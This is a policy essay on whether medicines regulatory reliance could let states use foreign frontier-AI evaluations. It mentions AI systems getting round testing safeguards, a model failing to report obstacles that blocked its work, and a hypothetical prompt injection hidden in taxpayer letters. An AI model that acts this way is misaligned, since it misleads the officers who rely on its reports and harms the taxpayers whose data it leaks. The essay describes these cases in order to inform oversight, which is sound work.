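# Regulatory reliance in medicines as a model for frontier AI evaluation

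## How medicines are approved and how frontier AI models are tested

Under regulatory reliance, one country's medicines regulator gives significant weight to another authority's assessment of a drug but still makes its own decision. Many regulators do this for at least some products because they have too few specialists for a full review. Governments now face a similar shortage with frontier AI models, the general-purpose systems at or near the limit of current capability. A handful of states have public bodies that can test these models for dangerous abilities. In the rest, people and ministries use the models anyway, relying largely on what the developers say about them. Whether reliance could help those states depends a good deal on how medicines are approved and how AI models are tested.

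### A medicine, from dossier to authorisation

A hypothetical company has developed a new tablet for high blood pressure. It spent years on laboratory and animal studies before testing the tablet in people. The first trials used a few dozen volunteers to learn what doses the body tolerates. Later trials involved some hundreds of patients and finally perhaps several thousand, who were randomly assigned the new tablet, a placebo or an older drug. To sell the tablet, the company submits all this evidence to a regulator in a dossier. Most of a dossier concerns quality, safety or efficacy. The quality data cover what is in the tablet, how the factory makes it, its impurities and its shelf life. The safety data cover toxicity studies in animals and side effects in people, and the efficacy data show whether the tablet lowers blood pressure in the patients who would take it.

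The regulator divides the dossier among its assessors. Chemists and pharmacists read the manufacturing data, toxicologists read the animal studies, and doctors and statisticians read the trial data. They look for weak points in the company's evidence but do not repeat the trials. Inspectors may visit factories and trial sites to check whether the records match what happened there. The assessors send the company lists of questions, such as why so many patients dropped out of one trial or why an impurity rose in one batch. At the European Medicines Agency, the active part of a review may take up to 210 days, not counting the time the company spends answering questions.

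At the end, the assessors write an assessment report on the data they examined, the questions they raised and the conclusions they reached. For the blood-pressure tablet, they might write that the main trial showed a clear benefit over placebo, but that older patients fainted more often, so they wanted a lower starting dose for them. European and American regulators publish versions of these reports after removing commercial secrets.

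The regulator decides whether to grant a marketing authorisation, the legal permission to sell the medicine in a given territory. It grants one if the benefits outweigh the risks for a stated use, and sets terms, including the dose, the warnings in the leaflet and the factories that may make the product. Each authorisation covers only one territory, so a company that wants to sell in forty countries needs close to forty authorisations, although the EU counts as one territory for most new drugs.

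If forty regulators each did a full review of the same drug, forty teams would read the same studies. A large agency has the staff for a full review, but a small one may have only a few dozen assessors to handle new drugs, generic copies, vaccines, changes to products already on sale, and counterfeits. The World Health Organization (WHO) has estimated that only about three in ten national regulators have the capacity to do all the work required of them. The others usually rely on reviews by other agencies, because reviewing every drug from scratch would make patients wait longer and leave assessors less time for work that no foreign agency can do for them, such as checking what local pharmacies actually sell.

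### A frontier model, from training to release

Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom requires a developer to submit a dossier for approval before releasing a frontier model. The developer trains the model on very large amounts of text and other data, then trains it further to follow instructions, refuse some requests and use software tools. Its own staff test the model during this process, and many of their tests measure how useful it is, for instance in programming. Governments are mostly interested in dangerous-capability evaluations, which are structured tests of whether a model can do something that would cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks, helping a novice make a biological weapon, or escaping its operators' control.

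To evaluate a model's hacking ability, testers might build an isolated network of computers with deliberate weaknesses and hide a short string of text on one of the machines. They give the model a command line, some tools and a limit on the number of steps, and instruct it to find the string. The model scans the network, writes attack code, fails, and tries something else. Because a model can succeed on one run and fail on the next, the testers repeat the exercise many times, across tasks from easy to very hard, and record how often it succeeds. They must then judge whether that success rate means the model would help a real attacker against a network with real defenders. That last step is the least settled. Government testers have yet to settle whether an evaluation should start from an explicit theory of how the ability leads to harm, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International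 consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a summary of where the testing bodies of ten governments agree and disagree.

The result also depends on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and settings that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. A model that fails with poor tools may pass with better ones, so a failure shows only that the model did not do the task under those conditions. The government bodies agree that testers should decide beforehand whether to measure best-case performance or performance in ordinary use, and should describe the elicitation in their report.

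Testers look at more than dangerous capabilities. Some evaluations measure what a model tends to do when nobody has asked for anything harmful, for example whether it cheats on a task or hides a mistake. Others measure what a determined user can make it do, with testers attacking the safeguards until the model answers a request it should refuse. The developer usually publishes a selection of the results with the model, in a document called a system card. Because the company writes it about its own product, a system card is closer to the summary at the front of a drug dossier than to the assessment report it can resemble.

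The developer may also give an AI institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, access to the model before release. The institute runs its own tests and reports the results to the developer, which may then fix weaknesses, for instance by strengthening a filter, before deciding whether to release the model. The institute does more than a drug regulator in one respect, because it produces new evidence, while drug assessors mostly examine the company's. In most other respects it does much less. It covers only a few kinds of harm and sees only what the developer agrees to show, and its findings do not lead to a legal decision.

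### Who runs the tests

The UK AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is the best-known public tester. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. In June 2025 the commerce secretary instructed CAISI to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and to help industry write voluntary standards, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). Private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research also test models, usually by arrangement with the developers.

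The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has stronger legal powers. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them and reduce serious risks. The Office can demand information, evaluate a model itself and, in serious cases, require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. But the Act does not require developers to get the Office's permission before releasing a model, whereas drug companies must wait for authorisation before selling a medicine.

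A state without such a body can still do some testing. Once a model is public, anyone can put a standard set of test questions to it for the price of the queries. It is harder to build serious tests of hacking or weapons knowledge, hire people who can interpret the results, and get access to a model before release or to a version without the safety filters. These cost money, and budgets differ widely even between rich countries. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the American centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, which would be roughly $80 million.

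Ten governments and government bodies discuss methods in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. CAISI founded the network in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and the new name reflects a narrower focus on the science of measurement. The UK is coordinator for 2026. The members met in San Diego in December 2025, and in February 2026 they published their points of agreement and open questions on evaluation. They agree on methods and on what a good report should contain, but none has committed to accepting another's results. NIST says part of the American role in the network is to advocate for US interests.

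Kenya is the network's only African member and the only one that the World Bank does not class as a high-income economy. Of all the members, its position is closest to that of the many states outside the network. Membership gives Kenya a useful say in how to test models, but this falls short of giving Kenyan officials a foreign evaluation that they could read and act on.

### American testing in late 2026

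Most of the leading developers are American, so other countries depend heavily on what the US government tests and shares. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a new scheme alongside CAISI. A small group of national security officials builds classified benchmarks for hacking ability, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). A model that reaches a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks the developer for access for up to 30 days before the first release to "trusted partners", organisations that get the model early. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the order does not give the government authority to approve or block a launch.

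On 3 August, a White House official confirmed that the administration had finalised the voluntary framework for these tests but gave no details of its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tests concern hacking. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House withheld the document, the metrics and the date on which companies would start using the framework. It had still not released the text as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

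The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the records under the Freedom of Information Act and received 132 pages in mid-September. It passed them to the AI critic Gary Marcus, who said they revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The administration later declined to produce key documents despite an agreement it had made with the nonprofit in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Reporting up to 6 December gives no sign that the White House has since published the framework.

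The Federation of American Scientists article objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors. Medicines regulators also write and apply their own standards, but this is tolerable because they publish the guidelines and, in the larger agencies, the reasoning behind each approval, so outsiders can catch some of the errors. The American framework has neither safeguard. The article proposes bringing in federally funded research centres as independent assessors, while leaving the final decision with government agencies.

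CAISI might have filled the gap, since it used to publish reports on how safely particular models performed. It has stopped, and in August members of Congress began asking why. By November the government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), it had no permanent leader, and officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, as two former officials told the Associated Press in the ABC News story. Some critics fear the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings. Others think closeness to the president could bring it influence and money. The more immediate problem for a foreign regulator is the lack of new American reports.

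The handling of three models released in September casts some doubt on whether the scheme is really voluntary. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on the 22nd, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the same day. The UK institute has typically tested such models before release. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports, relying on unnamed sources in *Politico*, that this time the White House asked both companies to withhold the models from the institute until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official told *Politico* that this was American policy for every new frontier model. The companies did not reply to Kelly's request for confirmation, so the account rests on officials and insiders. If the account is right, the companies delayed a close ally's testing in response to a request with no legal force.

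The White House has since added an arrangement for private audits. On 29 September the heads of leading AI companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor to check that the controls work, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire their auditors by 31 December and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). An audit of controls resembles an inspection of a drug factory's quality system more than a review of the drug.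 It could show that a company follows its own procedures without showing what the model can do.

Congress may go further. Three bills, none of which is law, would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with an evaluation regime and the power to block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to marketing authorisation, because a developer would need approval before each release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies, though most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues say MONITOR would in effect write the administration's current approach into law, which suggests that they, too, see the voluntary scheme as working rather like a licence.

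### Earlier comparisons with drug approval

Earlier work has compared AI oversight with drug regulation. *Safe before sale* (2023), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, drew lessons from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for overseeing the large models that underlie many AI products. The AI Now Institute, an American research body, followed with *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). Both dealt with domestic approval, specifically what a regulator should require from developers, at what stage, and with what power to refuse. US legislators have since taken up these questions in bills. Neither report covers a country that has no such regulator and must decide how much to rely on another body's review.

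No detailed proposal to apply medicines reliance to frontier AI seems to have appeared since, so the comparison has to start from how reliance and AI testing work now. A health ministry in Nairobi that is considering a frontier model for its clinics probably cannot test the model for hacking or weapons knowledge itself. Which parts of medicines reliance would let such a state use foreign evaluations in making its own decision, and which parts depend on things that AI testing does not yet have?

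## Reliance, recognition and the national decision

The standard guidance on reliance is WHO's *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021), which WHO wrote at the request of its member states. Its definitions determine how much work a relying authority keeps for itself and who can serve as a reference authority.

### Definitions and principles

Under the WHO's definition of reliance, a regulator may give "significant weight" to an assessment by another regulator or trusted institution, such as the WHO's prequalification team, which assesses medicines for UN buyers. The relying regulator remains independent and is responsible for its decision, including any mistakes carried over from the assessment it relied on.

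Recognition goes further than reliance because the authority accepts the other body's decision without doing its own assessment. This usually requires a binding legal provision. The WHO says there should also be evidence that the other body's requirements are sufficient to meet the recognising authority's own. A country can recognise foreign approvals unilaterally. In mutual recognition, two or more states agree to accept each other's decisions, and their governments may negotiate a treaty to do so.

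Suppose the European Medicines Agency (EMA) has approved the blood-pressure tablet described earlier. If Ghana's regulator reads the EMA's assessment reports and then authorises the tablet, it is relying on the EMA. If Ghanaian law treated European approval as sufficient, that would be recognition, and the regulator would not need to read the reports. The names of schemes can be misleading. Britain's International Recognition Procedure is a form of reliance, because the British regulator still reviews each application and can refuse it.

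The WHO sets out six principles for reliance. The first, universality, means that reliance suits rich regulators as well as poor ones, and a WHO survey found it especially common among the well-resourced. The second, sovereignty of decision-making, means that each authority chooses whether and how to rely on others and always keeps the final decision. Transparency requires a relying authority to disclose whom it relies on and why, and the WHO encourages reference authorities to publish their assessment reports. Respect for national and regional legal bases means that a regulator may practise reliance unless the law forbids it, even if no statute mentions it. Consistency means that products in the same category get the same treatment, so a regulator should not accept foreign work on one company's drug and then demand a full review of a rival's similar drug.

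The sixth principle, competence, applies to both sides. The reference authority should work to international standards and have a sound quality system. The relying authority needs people who can tell where a foreign conclusion does not fit local conditions, and the WHO expects this to involve senior staff. Reliance therefore reduces the number of experts a country needs but not to zero, so a ministry that relies on a foreign report on an AI model would still need staff who understand such models.

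The WHO also recommends that authorities rely on the original assessment, though it accepts that some will rely on a decision that was itself based on reliance. If one regulator reviews a drug, a second relies on the first and a third relies on the second, the third sees two foreign approvals, but only one team has read the trial data. Any mistake that team made would look like a finding that two regulators had checked. The same could happen with AI if ministries cited one another's approvals of a model while all of them depended on a single system card.

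For marketing authorisations, the WHO describes four levels of reliance. The relying authority does more of the assessment at each level:

1. It verifies sameness, meaning that the product in front of it is essentially the one the reference authority assessed. The WHO wants this check at every level.
2. It confirms that the foreign conclusions apply locally. Patients may have other diseases or take other medicines, and a tablet that keeps for three years in Stockholm may not do so in a hot, humid climate. Where such differences matter, the manufacturer has to supply evidence.
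3. It carries out an abridged assessment of the quality, safety and efficacy data, using the reference authority's reports.
4. It assesses the product jointly with other authorities, for example by giving the manufacturing data to one and the clinical data to another.

### A foreign-approved medicine in South Africa

The South African Health Products Regulatory Authority (SAHPRA) has turned these ideas into detailed procedures. Its *Reliance Guideline* (2024) recognises the work of regulators in the EU, Britain, Switzerland, Canada, Australia, Japan and the United States, among others. SAHPRA has since revised the guideline, and its *General ECTD & human medicines guidelines* list a seventh version dated June 2026. The main routes remain in use, and companies can propose a full, abridged, verified or collaborative review on the form in SAHPRA's *Screening Report Template for New Medicine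 Applications for Registration* (August 2026).

To register the blood-pressure tablet in South Africa, the company submits the dossier and proposes a review route for each of its two parts, clinical and quality. SAHPRA makes the final choice. It can choose different routes for the two parts, and even different reference authorities, because a foreign report may cover the trials in detail but include little about the factory.

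Under the 2024 guideline, a medicine that is new to South Africa but already approved by a recognised regulator qualifies for an abridged clinical review. The company still has to file the full trial data, but SAHPRA assessors work mainly from the overviews of the animal and human studies and from the foreign assessment reports. Gray (2025) writes in *How could more efficient use of reliance improve access* that evaluators rely on those reports rather than evaluate all the data and summaries that the applicant provides. The quality part of the application gets a verified review, in which assessors check the company's information against what the foreign regulator approved instead of judging it afresh. The company signs a declaration of sameness, and its South African application must include every change that the foreign regulator has approved since the original authorisation and leave out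 any change still pending there.

SAHPRA asks for much more than a certificate of approval. If the company relies on the EMA, it must submit the assessors' reports from days 80 and 150 of the European review, the lists of questions sent on days 120 and 180 with the company's answers, the joint and final assessment reports, and any later safety reviews. For a drug approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the file includes the medical, chemistry, pharmacology and statistical reviews, the approval letter, and a letter from the owner of the American authorisation agreeing to share the information. The guideline rules out public assessment reports as a substitute. This is stricter than the WHO's advice to use public reports as the primary source and ask for confidential ones when necessary. If the full reports do not arrive within three months of a request, the application goes to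 full review.

In practice South Africa has relied far more on the European regulator than on the American one. *Evaluation of the impact of reliance on the regulatory performance* (Danks, Semete-Makokotlela and colleagues, 2023) examined applications that SAHPRA handled between August 2019 and December 2022 while clearing a backlog. Of the 50 applications for new medicines that had an abridged clinical review, 36 came with reports from the EMA and 12 with reports from the Australian regulator. Only one had a clinical report from the FDA.

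The same 50 applications show how much of the decision stayed in South Africa. Danks and colleagues compared the approved South African product information with the reference authority's version. The two differed on permitted uses in 20 cases, on dosage in 22 and on contraindications (conditions in which a patient should not take the drug) in 37. In one case, SAHPRA added 13 contraindications that were not in the EMA's text. The sections on pregnancy and breastfeeding differed in 42 cases. The South African text was nearly always more restrictive.

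It is harder to say whether this was a good use of sovereignty. The study, which SAHPRA's chief executive co-wrote, interprets the differences partly as reluctance among clinical reviewers to trust foreign work. It suggests that the EMA could explain its labelling decisions better, and acknowledges that South African patients may differ in ways that matter. An extra warning based on a local fact, such as how many patients also take HIV medicines, fits the purpose of the WHO's second level, but one based only on a reviewer's caution may keep a useful drug from someone who needs it.

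South Africa's guideline also provides for recognition, but in May 2024 SAHPRA was still negotiating the agreements that recognition requires and had no procedure for implementing them.

### Why mutual recognition asks for more

The European Union has had a mutual recognition procedure for medicines since 1995. For example, a company that holds an authorisation in Portugal can ask Austria to recognise it. Portugal sends its assessment report and the approved product information, and Austria has 90 days to respond. Austria may object only if it sees a potential serious risk to public health. Its reviewers cannot insist on a more cautious leaflet simply because they prefer one, whereas the South African reviewers could and did. If the member states cannot settle a dispute, an EMA committee gives an opinion and the European Commission takes a decision that binds them all.

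Austria can accept this because Portugal applies the same EU legislation, receives the same kind of dossier and answers to the same courts. The WHO calls this equivalence, meaning a strong similarity between two regulatory systems that both sides have established and documented with objective evidence. This can include similar rules and practices, adherence to the same international standards, experience with each other's assessments, and staff exchanges. Proof of equivalence matters more for recognition than for reliance because recognition removes the second check. Errors in a weak Portuguese review would carry over to medicines sold in Austria, whereas a relying authority would have a chance to notice them.

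The EU-US agreement on factory inspections shows how long such proof can take. The two sides signed a mutual recognition agreement in 1998 but never fully carried out its original section on drug manufacturing. From 2014 they examined each other's inspection systems in earnest, with FDA staff observing audits of European inspectorates. A revised section took effect in November 2017, and the FDA accepted the last of the then 28 member states in July 2019. The FDA can now use an Italian inspection report instead of sending its own team, although both sides keep the right to inspect. The agreement covers only factories, so the FDA and the EMA still decide separately whether to approve each drug.

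States need a treaty or similar binding instrument to recognise each other's decisions, because their own laws normally give the decision to a national body. A Portuguese official's signature has legal effect in Austria only because Austria has agreed to this. Reliance requires no such instrument. SAHPRA can add a reference authority to its list, or stop using one, without asking anyone abroad.

Mutual recognition is a long way off for AI. The members of the evaluation network have not promised to accept one another's results, let alone shown that their testing systems are equivalent. More basically, AI institutes do not usually approve models, so there is no foreign approval to recognise. Other countries can still use their findings, which is consistent with the WHO's definition of reliance. Under that definition, a reference authority may be a trusted institution rather than a regulator,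 and others may rely on its work products as well as its decisions. An AI institute without any power over developers could therefore serve as a reference for a state that had a decision to make.

### Which decisions a foreign evaluation could inform

Many states may have no national decision to make about a frontier model itself, because most have nothing like marketing authorisation for these models.

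The best recent evidence comes from Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. They read the laws, guidance, strategies and draft legislation of 19 countries and the EU, chosen because they have some influence over how people use AI but no frontier developer of their own. The sample includes Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. They looked for provisions on four subjects: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models or verifying claims about them, prohibiting certain uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. When a full search found nothing on a subject, they recorded the absence.

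Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions on at least three of the four subjects. But only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. Almost none of the bodies that evaluate models had the power to act on their findings. The duties that Schwab and colleagues did find usually fell on organisations that use, buy or distribute AI, often through regulators whose mandates predate general-purpose AI.

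These figures probably make the world as a whole look better regulated than it is, because Schwab and colleagues selected jurisdictions partly for their influence, and a small state outside the sample is likely to have fewer rules. However, the 22 percent is a count of provisions and a poor guide to how strong each one is. The study also excludes defence and national security, where some governments may have done more. The data end on 30 July 2026, when Kenya and Nigeria were already drafting demanding obligations for AI providers.

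In September, leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission called for more control of frontier AI models. They pointed to AI systems that had recently got round testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). They want testing before launch to be mandatory, and they want companies to give qualified outside experts enough access to assess the risks, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Governments would coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members would consider a new international body to set standards and verify compliance.

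One of the requests comes close to reliance. The signatories want countries in every region to have access to the expertise and trusted evaluation they need to judge the technology. The leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore signed, but Stanciuc reports that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not. The United States has most of the leading developers, and the United Kingdom has the best-known public tester. Mandatory testing would also be less than an approval system, because a law could require a company to test its model and show the results to experts without letting anyone refuse the launch. Other states would then have better reports to read, but they would still have no authorisation to grant or withhold.

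A further statement, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), followed in November. In it, the governments involved said they aimed to lay the foundations for safe adoption and accepted that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

States without a frontier developer already make decisions about AI adoption. Every government decides what to buy and can write conditions into the contract. It also decides which tools its civil servants may use. In February 2025, Australia banned the products of the Chinese company DeepSeek from government devices. A medical-device regulator can refuse diagnostic software built on a language model, and a bank supervisor can object if a bank lets a model decide on loans. Data-protection authorities can also act, as Italy's did in January 2025 when it ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians'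 data.

The political analyst Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues set out to test, thinks that countries without frontier developers should concentrate on how AI is deployed, because they have little hope of constraining the American companies that build it. If so, the lack of an approval step is less damaging to reliance than it first appears. The WHO's guidance already covers inspections, clinical trials and safety monitoring as well as marketing authorisations. Countries can also draw on a foreign assessment when they decide whether to buy a model or license its use. That decision is narrower, because it concerns only whether a particular office may use a particular model for a particular task.

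The narrower question leaves out misuse by others. Refusing a model to the tax office does not stop a criminal in the same city from using it to break into the tax office's computers. AI institutes spend much of their effort on this kind of danger, and their findings bear most directly on whether a developer should release a model at all. A country with no say over release can still sensibly use foreign findings without making a decision about the product, for instance by repairing its networks faster when a report shows that a new model is good at attacking them.

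Agencies that decide separately can also reach inconsistent decisions. The customs service might insist on its own tests of a model that the tax office accepted based on a foreign report. The WHO asks medicines regulators to publish a list of their reference authorities and the criteria for choosing them. A government could do the same for AI through a central digital office, so that agencies don't each have to decide from scratch whose evaluations to trust.

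### A tax authority without a laboratory

The WHO wrote its four levels for medical products, so applying them to a government's use of an AI model is an extrapolation. A hypothetical case illustrates how far they apply. A country of eight million people has no AI institute. Its tax authority wants a frontier model to read taxpayers' letters, look up their files and draft replies, and the finance ministry must decide whether to allow it. The ministry has the developer's system card and a report by a foreign AI institute, which tested the model's hacking ability and tried to break its safeguards.

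The ministry first asks the supplier which version of the model it would deliver, and with which filters and tools. It also requires a signed declaration that the institute tested the same configuration, and a list of any changes since. South Africa asks drug companies for much the same thing. Deciding what should count as the same model is difficult, but if the supplier refuses to sign, the ministry should treat the institute's report as background reading.

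Local applicability is harder to judge, because much of what the ministry needs to know is not in the report. The institute may have tested the model in English, while taxpayers write in two other languages. It had no reason to check whether the model answers questions about the country's tax code correctly. Its attempts to break the model's safeguards are more useful, because a dishonest taxpayer could hide instructions in a letter telling the model to reveal another person's file. But the institute probably made those attempts through an ordinary chat window, not through scanned letters sent to a model connected to a tax database.

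The ministry also has to consider whether the model will still be available next year. In written answers to parliamentary questions, the Dutch state secretary Aerdts (2026) confirmed that Dutch and European users had abruptly lost access to Anthropic's frontier models after an American export-control decision in June, and that the loss affected all users. Testing the models for hacking ability would not have revealed this risk. A tax authority that lost access in the week returns were due would need a second supplier or enough staff to answer the letters by hand.

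For the abridged assessment, the ministry accepts the institute's work where it applies and tests the rest itself, which it can do without a laboratory. Tax officers could choose 400 old letters to which they know the correct answers, run them through the model and mark the drafts. A few technicians could write another 300 letters with hidden instructions. If none of the 300 succeeds, the ministry can be about 95 percent confident that the true success rate for letters of that kind is below 1 percent, since the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials. The officers' marks are the better guide on tax law, but the institute's report may still be the stronger evidence on deliberate attacks, because a skilled attacker would write letters of a different kind.

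The ministry then decides how the model may be used. It might let the model draft replies for an officer to check and sign, but not change a taxpayer's file or choose whom to audit. It might restrict each search to the file of the person who wrote the letter, which limits the damage if a hidden instruction gets through. The institute may have found the safeguards adequate for the general public, but the ministry can be stricter, and it answers to taxpayers if the model leaks their data.

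A country could assess a model jointly with a neighbour that has the same official languages and a similar plan. One ministry could test the model's replies while the other tested its resistance to hidden instructions. They could also send the supplier a joint list of questions, which it might take more seriously from two customers than from one. Each country would still make its own decision, and one might refuse a model that the other allowed, perhaps because its own tax files are easier to steal.

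## Sameness of the tested product and the product in use

A foreign report is useful to the tax ministry only if it describes the model that the ministry will use. Medicines regulators have the same problem with every product they approve through reliance, and have a fairly exact idea of what counts as the same product.

Under the WHO definition, two medicines are the same if their essential characteristics are identical. The blood-pressure tablet sold in Ghana should have the same composition, strength and pharmaceutical form as the one the EMA assessed. The company should make it by the same process, buy the active ingredient from the same suppliers and sell it for the same intended use. Differences do not automatically rule out reliance, but the company has to justify them, and the relying authority has to consider their possible effects. Translating the leaflet is harmless, but a new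 supplier of the active ingredient might use a process that leaves a different impurity.

Authorities verify sameness mostly through documents. The company declares that the product is the same, and an assessor compares the ingredients, specifications, factory addresses and shelf life in the application with those in the foreign report. Many authorities also ask for a certificate of pharmaceutical product, in which a foreign regulator confirms the medicine's status in its own market. *Best practices for unilateral reliance for initial marketing authorization and post-approval changes* (2025), from the drug industry's international federation, IFPMA, argues that legalising or translating these certificates can slow a reliance review without adding scientific value. The industry has an interest in less paperwork, but it is right that an embassy stamp on a certificate is no evidence of what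 is in a tablet. If an authority still has doubts, its laboratory can test how much active ingredient a tablet contains, how fast it dissolves and which impurities are present.

### When the approved medicine changes

Most medicines change in some way after approval. The company may move production to a larger factory, replace a supplier or add a warning to the leaflet. Regulators sort such changes by how much harm they could do. In its guidance on generic medicines, WHO (2016) distinguishes notifications, minor variations and major variations. A notification covers a change with little or no likely effect on the product, such as a new company name at the same factory. The company can usually make the change first and report it at once or within the year. For a minor variation, it typically files the evidence and waits for a set period in which the authority may object. A major variation,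 such as a new way of making the active ingredient, needs approval first.

A company that sells a medicine in many countries has to get a manufacturing change approved in each of them. Suppose the EMA approves a new manufacturing process for a blood-pressure tablet in March and Ghana approves it the following January. For ten months the company must either make the tablet in two ways or set aside old stock for Ghana. South Africa requires an application to include every change the reference authority has already approved, so the two versions match at the start, but they can differ again after the next change. If Ghana refuses the new process, later European findings will concern a product that Ghanaians do not take. A relying authority can reduce the gap by also starting from the reference authority's assessment when it reviews each change.

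Regulators sometimes let a medicine drift from the product it was compared with. A biosimilar is a close copy of a biological medicine, which is made by living cells and so varies slightly between batches. The *Consultation document* from the MHRA, the British medicines regulator, requires the maker to show that the copy is highly similar to the original before it gets a licence, but not again afterwards, even if the manufacturing process changes. The regulator reviews such a change by comparing the copy with its own earlier version. Ten small, acceptable changes could therefore take the copy further from the original than anyone would have allowed in one step. The same could happen if a ministry compared each update of an AI model only with the previous one, so it should compare each update with the version that the foreign institute tested.

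### Software that changes by design

Medical-device software is closer to an AI model than a medicine is, since a manufacturer can change it overnight in every hospital that uses it. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum's *Playbook for Medical Device Regulatory Reliance Programs* (2026) advises authorities that rely on foreign reviews to set up a process for confirming that a device and its intended use are identical to those covered by the foreign decision, with a justification for any differences.

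IMDRF offers the definition used by Brazil's regulator, ANVISA, as a possible starting point. An "essentially identical" device has the same technical specifications, intended use, manufacturer, manufacturing process and study results as the approved one. The specifications include composition and physical, chemical, mechanical, electrical and biological properties. The definition works well for a hip implant, but software has hardly any of these properties. A manufacturer can also rewrite much of the code for a new release while keeping the same intended use and citing the same studies. The playbook covers software but has no separate test of sameness for it.

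IMDRF wants a relying authority to decide in advance how it will learn of later changes, recalls and withdrawals, and whether a device stays eligible after leaving the reference authority's market. The authority can require manufacturers to report foreign regulators' actions to it. IMDRF also warns that countries differ in which changes manufacturers must report, so an authority that waits for news from abroad may never hear of a change that matters to it.

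The United States has a way of dealing with frequent updates. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices, which it finalised two years later, asks for three documents:

- a description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make;
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining the software, testing it and releasing the update, including the results that a new version must reach;
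- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the protocol keeps the risks under control.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application, provided it follows the protocol.

A hypothetical program that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays might have a plan that allows the company to retrain it on images from new brands of scanner. The company could release a retrained version only if that version found at least 92 percent of the collapsed lungs in a set of images kept out of training and raised no more false alarms than before. A version that also looked for tumours would need a new application however well it scored, because looking for tumours is a different use.

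Under such a plan, American hospitals may be running version 7 when the FDA reviewed only version 1, so sameness can no longer mean that the reviewed version is the one in use. A relying authority would have to rely on the plan as well as the original review, which means checking that the test images represent local patients and getting the results for each new version. The FDA, Health Canada and the MHRA published shared principles for these plans in October 2023, but the principles do not oblige any of them to accept a plan that another has approved.

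### What counts as the same model

People usually identify an AI model by its name, but the name covers several parts that can change separately. The weights are the billions of numbers that the model acquires in training. The developer or customer adds a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before each conversation. The model may have tools, such as a search engine or access to a database, and safeguards that block some requests and answers. A customer may fine-tune it, which means training it further on the customer's own examples. The model's behavior also depends on its settings, such as how long it reasons before it answers, and on the language in which people write to it.

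A recent OpenAI release shows how much the system prompt can matter. In two tests, GPT-6.2 Astra failed more often than its predecessor to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, instructions it added in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. A programmer who uses Codex gets the instructions automatically. The tax authority connects its own software to the model, so it would have to write similar instructions and test them. Otherwise the model might fail to open a taxpayer's file and draft a reply anyway without mentioning the problem, and the officer who signs the letter might not notice. A test of GPT-6.2 Astra in Codex would make it look more reliable than it is for the tax office, while a test of the same model without the instructions would make it look less reliable than it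 is for the programmer.

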